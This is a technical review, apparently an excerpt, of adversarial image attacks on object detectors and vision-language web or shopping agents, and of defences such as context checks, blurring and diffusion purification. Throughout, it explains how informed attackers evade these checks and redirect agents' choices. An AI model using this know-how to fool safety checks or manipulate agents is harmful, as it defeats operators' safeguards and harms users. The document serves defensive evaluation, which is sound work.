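| Plausible scene | 30 | 93.0 | 53.5 | 82.8 | 36.1 |

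Planning a plausible scene greatly helps an attacker who has a copy of the victim detector. With a perturbation budget of 30 on VOC, 93 per cent of attempts both fool the detector and pass the check. Against unseen detectors with a budget of 10, the same approach succeeds in only about a fifth to a quarter of attempts.

Those low rates do not necessarily mean that the check works well against transferred attacks. Cai and colleagues do not report how often the perturbation fooled the unseen detectors without the check. Many attempts probably failed because the perturbation did not transfer.

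Random labels are also a weak test of a context check. An attack that relabels a room full of chairs as a dog, a bus and a bird has more chances to produce an inconsistency than a target-only attack, which changes a single chair. At a budget of 10 on VOC, when the attacker has access to the victim model, the target-only attack succeeds in 48 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for random labels. A defender who tests only against random labels will therefore overestimate how well the check works.

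Some attempts that count as failures still mislead the detector. In one, the attacker tried to make the detector label a horse as a cat, and it labelled the horse as a sheep instead. An operator who needs the correct label would count this as a harmful error, so the success rates understate the damage to the detector's output.

The same study includes a rare test of an input filter together with a context check. Cai and colleagues lightly compressed the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 95 and concluded that their attack was resilient. Its average success against the unseen detectors fell only from 53.5 to 49.2 per cent at a budget of 30, but it fell by about a third, from 26.3 to 17.4 per cent, at a budget of 10. The attacker had not prepared for the compression, and JPEG affects an image differently from a median blur. The result is a reason to test a blur and a context check together,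 but it does not show that the combination would work against an informed attacker.

Feedback helps the attacker considerably. On VOC, at a budget of 10, success against the unseen detectors was 23 to 28 per cent with a single planned attempt and 36 to 46 per cent after five rounds in which the attacker learned whether the previous attempt had worked. An operator can make this feedback harder to get by not revealing the check's decisions and by watching for repeated submissions of nearly the same image.

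Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker and the victim have the same co-occurrence table and similar data, but acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. A table built from an operator's own cameras might reject combinations that a public dataset permits. Cai and colleagues did not test how much protection such a table would give. They suggest that defenders keep updating their training data and labels and develop richer models of context.

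### Adding position and size

In *GLOW* (2024), Bao, Liu and colleagues developed an attack that also accounts for where objects usually appear and how large they are, which a pairwise table ignores. They ran it on 3,792 COCO photographs with a budget of 30, using Faster R-CNN as the attacker's detector and DETR, a transformer-based detector, as the unseen victim.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed the target's label and passed a co-occurrence check, and the percentage that also met a measure of layout. An image meets the layout measure if more than half of its layout matches that of at least one annotated photograph. The ranges cover three sets of target labels, from those least related in meaning to the objects in the picture to those most closely related.

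| Attack | Attacker holds victim: passes co-occurrence | Also meets layout measure | Unseen victim: passes co-occurrence | Also meets layout measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 64–87 | 11–20 | 8–23 | 1–3 |
| Same false label for every object | 89–91 | 18 | 21–38 | 1–3 |
| Earlier context-aware attack | 86–90 | 7–9 | 18–34 | 1–2 |
| GLOW | 85–89 | 20–22 | 21–35 | 2–4 |

GLOW does no better on the co-occurrence check alone than an attack that gives every object the same label. The pairwise rule cannot flag lists with a single category, which is therefore a serious gap in practice. The layout measure separates the methods better. It rejects about three quarters of the GLOW attacks that pass the co-occurrence check on the attacker's own detector, and about nine tenths of those that pass it on the unseen detector.

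The experiment does not establish that adding position and size to a table would stop most attacks. Bao and colleagues used the layout measure only for evaluation and do not report how many clean photographs meet it. If many clean photographs fail, an operator could not use the measure to detect attacks. SCEME already uses position and size, and the informed attack in *ADC* still evades it. GLOW's attacks aim for a natural layout but do not optimise against a learned model of layout.

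GLOW's advantage also depends on the false label. When the label is closely related to the objects already in the picture, changing the other objects as well adds little, because the label already suits the scene. In this case, 20 per cent of target-only attacks and 21 per cent of GLOW attacks pass both tests on the attacker's own detector.

Attackers have more freedom if they don't care which object changes. In that case, 32 to 35 per cent of GLOW attacks on COCO produced the wanted label somewhere in a natural layout. This measure is more lenient than the one behind the table's 20 to 22 per cent, because results did not have to pass the co-occurrence check. When the attacker wanted exactly two objects of the chosen category, the figure dropped to between 13 and 15 per cent, and it was 1 per cent against the unseen detector.

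Bao and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of attacked results on VOC. People preferred GLOW's results to those of the earlier context-aware attack in 70 per cent of comparisons in one setting and 58 per cent in the other. This supports the claim that GLOW's layouts look more natural, but the researchers did not test whether people would recognise the labels as false when checking them against the photograph.

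### New attacks and defences in 2026

Vision-language models have a similar weakness. Earlier attacks that hid an object from these models often made them mention things that were not in the image, which could have revealed the attack. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) describes a white-box attack that hides an object while keeping the rest of the description coherent. In the reported tests, descriptions kept up to 86 per cent of the other objects and contained up to three times less invented content than under attacks that suppress the model's attention to the object. The paper does not test the attack against a context check, but the result suggests that defenders should not rely on hidden objects leaving an obvious gap or a strange replacement.

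One response to these attacks is to check whether two models agree about an image, rather than whether the scene is plausible. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) run an object detector and an instance-segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same image and compare the results. If only one model detects a person beside a car, the check counts a mismatch, even though a car and a person can form a normal scene.

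Two reports match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently. If $M$ is the number of matches, and $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers of objects that the two models report, the consistency score simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and six match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A low score raises an alarm.

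Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving photographs from the BDD100K dataset, with a perturbation budget of 16. When the attack targeted only one model, every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best pairs, which had similar architectures, reached 0.999. Attacks transferred easily between the models in these pairs, but the two models made different mistakes, so their outputs no longer matched.

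They also tested attackers who target both models. The average score was 0.91 on clean images and at most 0.1 when the attack targeted one model. It rose to 0.34 when the attack targeted both, and to 0.52 when the attack also rewarded agreement between the models' answers. The AUC against this informed attack was still 0.95 in the setting that favoured agreement most.

That is a much better result than SCEME's against an informed attacker, but the two tests are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's objective could be improved, so a stronger attack might lower the AUC further. The accuracy figures in this test match those of a pair with different architectures, which was not among the best pairs against attackers unaware of the defence, so the test does not show how the recommended pairs would perform against an informed attacker.

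The attack was also much more destructive than one that keeps a scene plausible. On a scale from 0 to 100, mean average precision fell from 29.8 to 1.2 for one model and from 19.8 to 2.7 for the other, so the models got nearly everything in the picture wrong. If both models instead report ten objects and disagree about the label of only one, the score is 18/20, or 0.90, almost the same as the clean average of 0.91. A threshold on the whole-image score would probably miss this attack, even though it fooled only one model.

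Comparing the models object by object would expose the mismatch but raise more false alarms, since the models disagree about some objects even in clean images. Chen and colleagues report that their detector caught a physical patch aimed at traffic signs, so it can detect some local attacks. An operator would still need to test it on small label changes in crowded scenes. The two models together take up 350 megabytes and process 20 images per second.

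### Generators and learned context checks

The attacks on SCEME, on the co-occurrence checks and on the pair of models all optimise each image separately. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that trains a perturbation generator against a learned context check and then tests it on that check. GAMA comes closest, but it uses a co-occurrence matrix rather than a learned check.

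The grey-box results suggest that an attacker could build a substitute for SCEME and train a generator against it. The generator's task would be harder than that of the attack in *ADC*, which works on one photograph at a time. For each new photograph, the generator would have to produce a suitable false scene in a single pass and keep hundreds of regions from looking unusual. The 80 per cent joint success in *ADC* therefore can't be used to estimate how well a generator would do.

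## Choosing and testing a defence

Published results rarely match an operator's own model, images and likely attackers, so the operator has to test a defence before relying on it. The same test procedure works for a median blur, a context-consistency check or both together.

### A test in six steps

1. Decide what the attacker knows and wants. Write down whether the attacker holds the victim model or a surrogate, whether they know the defence, which wrong answers count as success, and the perturbation budget. These assumptions are too narrow if a slightly better prepared attacker does much better.
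2. Measure the clean cost on images like those the system will receive. For a check, count every clean image it flags as a loss. Score small objects and unusual scenes separately, because a defence can fail on them while the average still looks acceptable.
3. Run several generator attacks on the same images, without the defence and then with it. The defence fails if accuracy under attack does not rise, as happened with the median blur against three of the five VOC-trained generators. Include a strong attack that optimises each image separately, since the best of these now transfer better than generators.
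4. Compare defences at equal clean cost. Run each one at several strengths and compare the settings that lose the same accuracy on clean images. An elaborate defence fails here if a simple one does equally well.
5. Repeat the attacks with knowledge of the defence. Put the blur inside the optimisation, or in front of the surrogate while the generator trains, and penalise any perturbation that makes the check raise an alarm. The defence fails if its advantage disappears. The test itself has failed if accuracy stays high even at an enormous budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel at will should win.
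6. Report the worst case, with intervals. Count an image as safe only if the defence withstands every attack on it. If two attacks each fool 30 per cent of images, but different ones, an attacker who picks the better attack for each image fools 60 per cent. If the interval around an improvement includes zero, the test has not shown that the defence helps.

How well a filter works depends on what the attacker prepared for. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested JPEG compression on photographs containing text, with a perturbation budget of 8. Under strong compression, at quality 20, the model kept 66.9 per cent accuracy. Some of the perturbations could survive compression, but only at qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered this accuracy to 57.1 per cent. At quality 50, close to the original range,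 the extra perturbation made almost no difference. An operator testing a 5 × 5 median blur should likewise include attackers who prepared for several window sizes.

The result also depends on the attack. PRAC, from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), perturbs a product picture so that a shopping agent chooses that product. Lin and colleagues report that JPEG compression cut its success rate on one model from 93.3 to 21.6 per cent, about the rate at which the agent chose the product without the attack. The success rate of another attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), fell only from 88.6 to 70.1 per cent under JPEG.

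An operator can choose the wrong defence by comparing defences that reduce accuracy on clean inputs by different amounts. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports clean accuracy and attack success for several defences, each tested alone. The attack alters one picture on a web page, within a perturbation budget of 16, so that an AI agent clicks on it.

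| Defence | Accuracy on clean tasks (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3 | 75.2 |
| Random noise, up to 8 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Random noise, up to 16 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| Caption-consistency check | 92.5 | 90.5 |

The stronger noise stops the most attacks, but it makes the agent fail 41.5 per cent of clean tasks. The weaker noise and the Gaussian blur stop about the same number of attacks, but the noise lowers clean-task success by 9.8 points, while the blur doesn't lower it at all. The caption check compares the agent's interpretation of each picture with a separately written caption. It lowers clean-task success by 7.5 points and stops almost no attacks, because the attack can change which picture the agent selects without changing how the agent describes any of them.

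The accuracies start at 100 per cent because the experimenters used only tasks that the undefended agent had completed. This excludes tasks that the agent could complete only with a defence, so the results probably overstate how much the defences reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

### Diffusion purification and the disputes about it

A diffusion model learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. A purifier uses it to clean an image that may carry a perturbation. It first adds noise on purpose:

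$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

Here $x'$ is the incoming image, $z$ is random noise, and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The added noise hides much of the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in several steps and fills in what such pictures normally contain. Real detail can disappear in the same way, so a higher noise level reduces accuracy more on clean images.

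Researchers disagree about how to test such a purifier because it is hard to attack properly. An attacker who optimises through it must trace the effect of each pixel through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The attacker must also average over many runs, because each run adds different noise and so gives a different image. A badly built attack can fail for these reasons and make the purifier look robust.

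Lin and colleagues summarise the dispute over how robust purifiers are. Lee and Kim (2023) attacked purifiers using knowledge of the defence and found less robustness than earlier tests had reported. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that purifiers get most of their robustness from randomness. *DiffBreak* (2025) evaluates a purifier by a majority vote over several purified copies of each image. A single run can produce a wrong answer where a vote would not, so a single-run test and a voting test can rate the same purifier differently.

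### AgenticPure

Lin and colleagues' test protocol, AgenticPure, covers most of the six steps. They mainly test an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. The agent sees a web-shop page of 960 by 540 pixels with five product photos and must pick the product named in the search box. The attacker perturbs the photo of one wrong product so that the agent picks it.

The perturbation budget is 64, which is large enough to see, although two annotators still recognised the perturbed products as reliably as clean ones. The attacker knows the model and the task but not the defence. The hardest perturbations are designed to still work after the processing a web shop might apply, including JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

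A context check would not help on these pages. Choosing any of the five products is normal for the agent, so a wrong choice would not stand out.

The main purifier, which Lin and colleagues call DC-4, is a fast version of a method called Divide-and-Conquer. It cuts the page into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, the input size of its diffusion model. It adds noise at level 0.4 to the 15 per cent of the page that most strongly activates the agent's vision system, and at level 0.2 to the rest. It then removes the noise in four steps and joins the tiles. The agent bases its decision on the average of its outputs for four purified copies.

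DC-4 lowered accuracy on 200 clean pages from 93 to 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues then ran JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction (fewer colour shades) and random noise at many strengths. For each, they chose the setting that lowered clean accuracy the most without exceeding a 3.0-point drop. Against perturbations built to survive web processing, accuracy on 60 pages was 85.0 per cent with DC-4 (95 per cent interval 76.7 to 92.5) and 40.0 per cent with the best of the three other transformations (28.3 to 51.7). With no defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 38.3 per cent. The three transformations may therefore have recovered very little accuracy.

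The losses on clean images are uncertain. The interval for DC-4 runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points, so a low-compute setting with a measured loss of 4 or 5 points might be an equally fair match. This does not change the outcome, because even the strongest compression tested, JPEG at quality 10, kept only 68.3 per cent while losing 7.5 points on clean images.

None of the matched transformations is a median blur, so the experiment does not show how well one would work. The nearest evidence comes from a side test of the JPEG and Gaussian blur defences used against PRAC. Those defences kept accuracy at 95.0 to 96.7 per cent against PRAC at a budget of 8, but at only 28.3 to 31.7 per cent against the perturbations built to survive web processing. A median blur works differently from a Gaussian one, but an attacker who has prepared for blurring is hard to stop with either.

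The samples are small, and one page out of 60 changes a score by 1.7 points. Chance also affects the results. DC-4 scored 87.5 per cent on the worst of all eight perturbations for each page but 85.0 on the worst of just three of them, which would be impossible without random noise in the defence. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many pages. Still, DC-4's lead over the best low-compute transformation is much too large to be an accident of the first 60 pages. When Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 273 new pages, DC-4 kept 83.2 per cent and the best low-compute transformation 44.0. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 78.3 and 28.3.

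DC-4's success depended on the overall amount of noise, not on finding the perturbed area. Applying the lower noise level everywhere changed its accuracy by no more than chance could explain. With a single level for the whole page, accuracy under attack was 51.7 per cent at level 0.1, 85.0 at 0.2 and 88.3 at 0.3, while the loss in clean accuracy rose from 1.0 to 4.0 and then 7.0 points. At level 0.4, the loss in clean accuracy reached 15.5 points and accuracy under attack fell to 81.7 per cent, because the purifier was destroying the products as well as the perturbation.

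### Text and resizing

Earlier purifiers shrink every image to the size their diffusion model takes, which reduces small letters in a large photograph to a few pixels. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Shrinking each image to 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, while purifying tiles at the original resolution lowered it by 4.0 points. On the web-shop pages, the drops were 16.5 and 3.0 points.

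The 4.0-point loss on clean images depends on a majority vote over 20 purified copies. With single runs, the same purifier lost 10.8 points, averaged over four runs. One run on such a photograph takes 1.41 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, so the 20 runs needed for the smaller loss would take about 28 seconds in sequence.

The result for text also transfers poorly to the second model. There, shrinking clean images lowered the text score by 58.8 points, while DC-4 at the original resolution lowered it by about 26.5. Keeping the resolution helps, but it does not guarantee a small loss on clean text, so anyone protecting a system that reads road signs or labels should measure this loss separately.

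### When the attacker knows about the purifier

In the harder test, the attacker optimises through the defence on the same page the agent will see. The table gives accuracy on 60 pages under the worst perturbation for each page. DC-4+ is DC-4 with more noise outside the marked area.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Defence-unaware attack (%) | Defence-aware attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
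| Random noise, standard deviation 16 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Purifier, single noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The lightweight transformations lose nearly all their protective effect once the attacker accounts for them, as in earlier work. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) reports that JPEG, noise and DiffPure all stopped an attack on vision-language models until the attacker included the defence in the optimisation. The same change raised the PRAC attack's success rate from 21.6 to 53.3 per cent.

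Lin and colleagues describe the purifiers' results as upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them further. When they ran the attack three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, the accuracy of the single-level purifier fell from 95 to 80 per cent, so the original attack had stopped too early. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 95.0 per cent, but this is weak evidence that it withstands a longer attack. It had scored just 57.5 per cent on the full set, so either the 20 pages were unusually easy or the check used a weaker version of the attack. They report no such check for DC-4+, which has the best result.

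### How many alarms are real

A detector's catch rate and false alarm rate do not tell an operator how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $q$ of images carries an attack, and the check catches a share $d$ of those and flags a share $f$ of clean images, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{qd}{qd + (1-q)f}$$

Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which one in 1,000 is attacked. The check catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 10 per cent of clean images. It then flags 80 of the 100 attacked images and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,070 alarms are real.

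Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more than improving the catch rate. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that were real only from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent. SCEME, the learned check for Faster R-CNN, caught 93 per cent of relabelled stop signs at a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, and 54 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. If those rates held for whole images, the stricter setting would catch 54 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in three would be real. The operator would miss 39 more attacks but get nearly 9,900 fewer false alarms.

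In the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08 per cent for half of the alarms to be real. If a check raises no alarm on $n$ clean images, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is about $3/n$. The operator would need around 3,750 clean images with no alarms to confirm a rate as low as 0.08 per cent.

These figures assume that the attacker doesn't know about the check. On VOC, SCEME flagged label changes made with knowledge of the check about as rarely as it flagged clean images. An alarm from a check that flags both equally often would leave the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000.

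### What to do after an alarm

Having a person check every alarm soon becomes impractical. At ten seconds per image, a person would need 28 hours to review the 10,070 alarms in the example. A second automatic test can shorten the queue. If it also catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 5 per cent of clean images, and its errors are independent of the first test's, 64 real alarms and about 500 false ones remain, so 11 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. Two tests that both react to small or unusual objects would not be independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

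The best response to an alarm is one that does little harm if the alarm is false. In Kadvil and Tal's captioning defence, for example, a false alarm only wastes time. A shop could ask for another photograph. A car that discards a frame because a sign looks out of place loses the sign, so it is safer for the car to slow down while it takes more frames. An attacker may even want to trigger the alarm if the system stops working in response.

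The operator should keep the original image as well as the blurred one, because a reviewer may need the detail that the filter removed. Having people inspect a random sample of images that raised no alarm can also help estimate how many attacks the check missed, since the only attacks among the flagged images are the ones it caught.

### A blur in front of a context check

A blur changes the labels that the check receives, which sometimes helps the attacker. In the street photograph where an attacker has made the detector label the crosswalk as a boat, the co-occurrence check raises an alarm only because the detector also finds the stop sign. If a median blur makes the detector miss that small sign but still report the boat, the check accepts the remaining labels.

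The blur can also help by restoring "crosswalk", which leaves no inconsistency for the check to detect. Which effect dominates depends on the size of the objects and the strength of the perturbation. A learned check such as SCEME has a further problem, since it learned what normal regions look like from unfiltered images. The operator would have to reset its threshold using blurred clean images, and perhaps retrain it.

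To avoid this loss of evidence, the operator can instead run the detector on both the filtered and unfiltered images, apply the context check to the labels from the unfiltered one, and treat a disagreement between the two sets of labels as a separate warning. This doubles the detection computation. If the context check flags 10 per cent of clean images and the comparison flags 5 per cent, acting on either warning could produce false alarms on up to 15 per cent of clean images. Requiring both warnings would produce false alarms on at most 5 per cent.

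Neither Aich and colleagues nor the web-agent experiments tested a blur together with a consistency check. Cai and colleagues filtered images before their check, but they used JPEG compression instead of a blur. He and colleagues' results on combined defences are a reason not to assume that two weak defences make a strong one.

A fair test of combining median blurring with a context-consistency check needs four versions of the system: one with neither defence, one with only the blur, one with only the check and one with both. The tester counts how often each version accepts a correct answer, accepts a wrong one or raises an alarm, on clean and on attacked images. On clean images, alarms and accepted wrong answers are both failures, so their combined rate can serve as the clean failure rate. The combination is worth using if, at the same clean failure rate, the system accepts fewer wrong answers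 under attack with both defences than with either alone.

### Blur, purifier or adversarial training

The results for the three main options come from different models, images and attacks, so the table describes them but cannot rank them.

| | 3 × 3 median blur | Diffusion purifier (DC-4) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cost | 3.8 points on three ImageNet classifiers | 3.0 points on web-shop pages, 4.0 to 26.5 on text | About 30 points on an ImageNet classifier |
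| Extra work per image | Sorting nine values for each colour value | About 1 second per run on an H100, with four runs per page | None |
| Training | None | None, given a ready-made diffusion model | Retraining the victim model |
| Defence-unaware attacks | Recovers 8 to 22 points against GAMA, loses accuracy against some other generators | Recovers at least 47 points at a budget of 64 | Five generators change accuracy by about one point at most |
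| Defence-aware attacks | Fails on small single-label images | Keeps 57.5 per cent accuracy at most | Not part of the generator tests |

Adversarial training does not stop every transferred attack either. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DRA, an attack that first fine-tunes its surrogate model, caused errors on 70.8 per cent of images in the adversarially trained model, while the generators caused errors on at most 46 per cent. Against DiffPure, DRA's rate was 75.3 per cent.

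When attacks are rare, all three defences cause more errors than they prevent. At one attack in 1,000 images, DC-4 is worth running on every image only if a successful attack does about 64 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Against the COCO-trained GAMA generator, the factor is about 175 for the median blur and roughly 870 for adversarial training. Harm on that scale is plausible for a misread stop sign or a fraudulent purchase, but not for a wrongly sorted holiday photograph.

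A median blur is the reasonable choice when the operator cannot retrain the model or take seconds to process each image, a test has shown that the blur only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images, and attackers have little reason to study the system. It suits large objects better than small ones. It should not be the only protection where attackers have much to gain, because they can adapt their attacks to it.

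A diffusion purifier suits high-value decisions that don't have to be made quickly, such as an agent's purchase. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* dismisses such purifiers as too slow for interactive agents. That objection is weaker for DC-4, a faster version that takes 1.05 seconds per run on a web-shop page, compared with 45.6 seconds for the original 200-step version. Four runs per page are still far too slow for live video. The operator also has to keep the original image resolution and test the purifier against an attacker who knows about it.

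Adversarial training makes sense for someone who controls the model's training, needs an immediate answer for each image, and expects attacks often enough to justify a large loss of accuracy on clean images.
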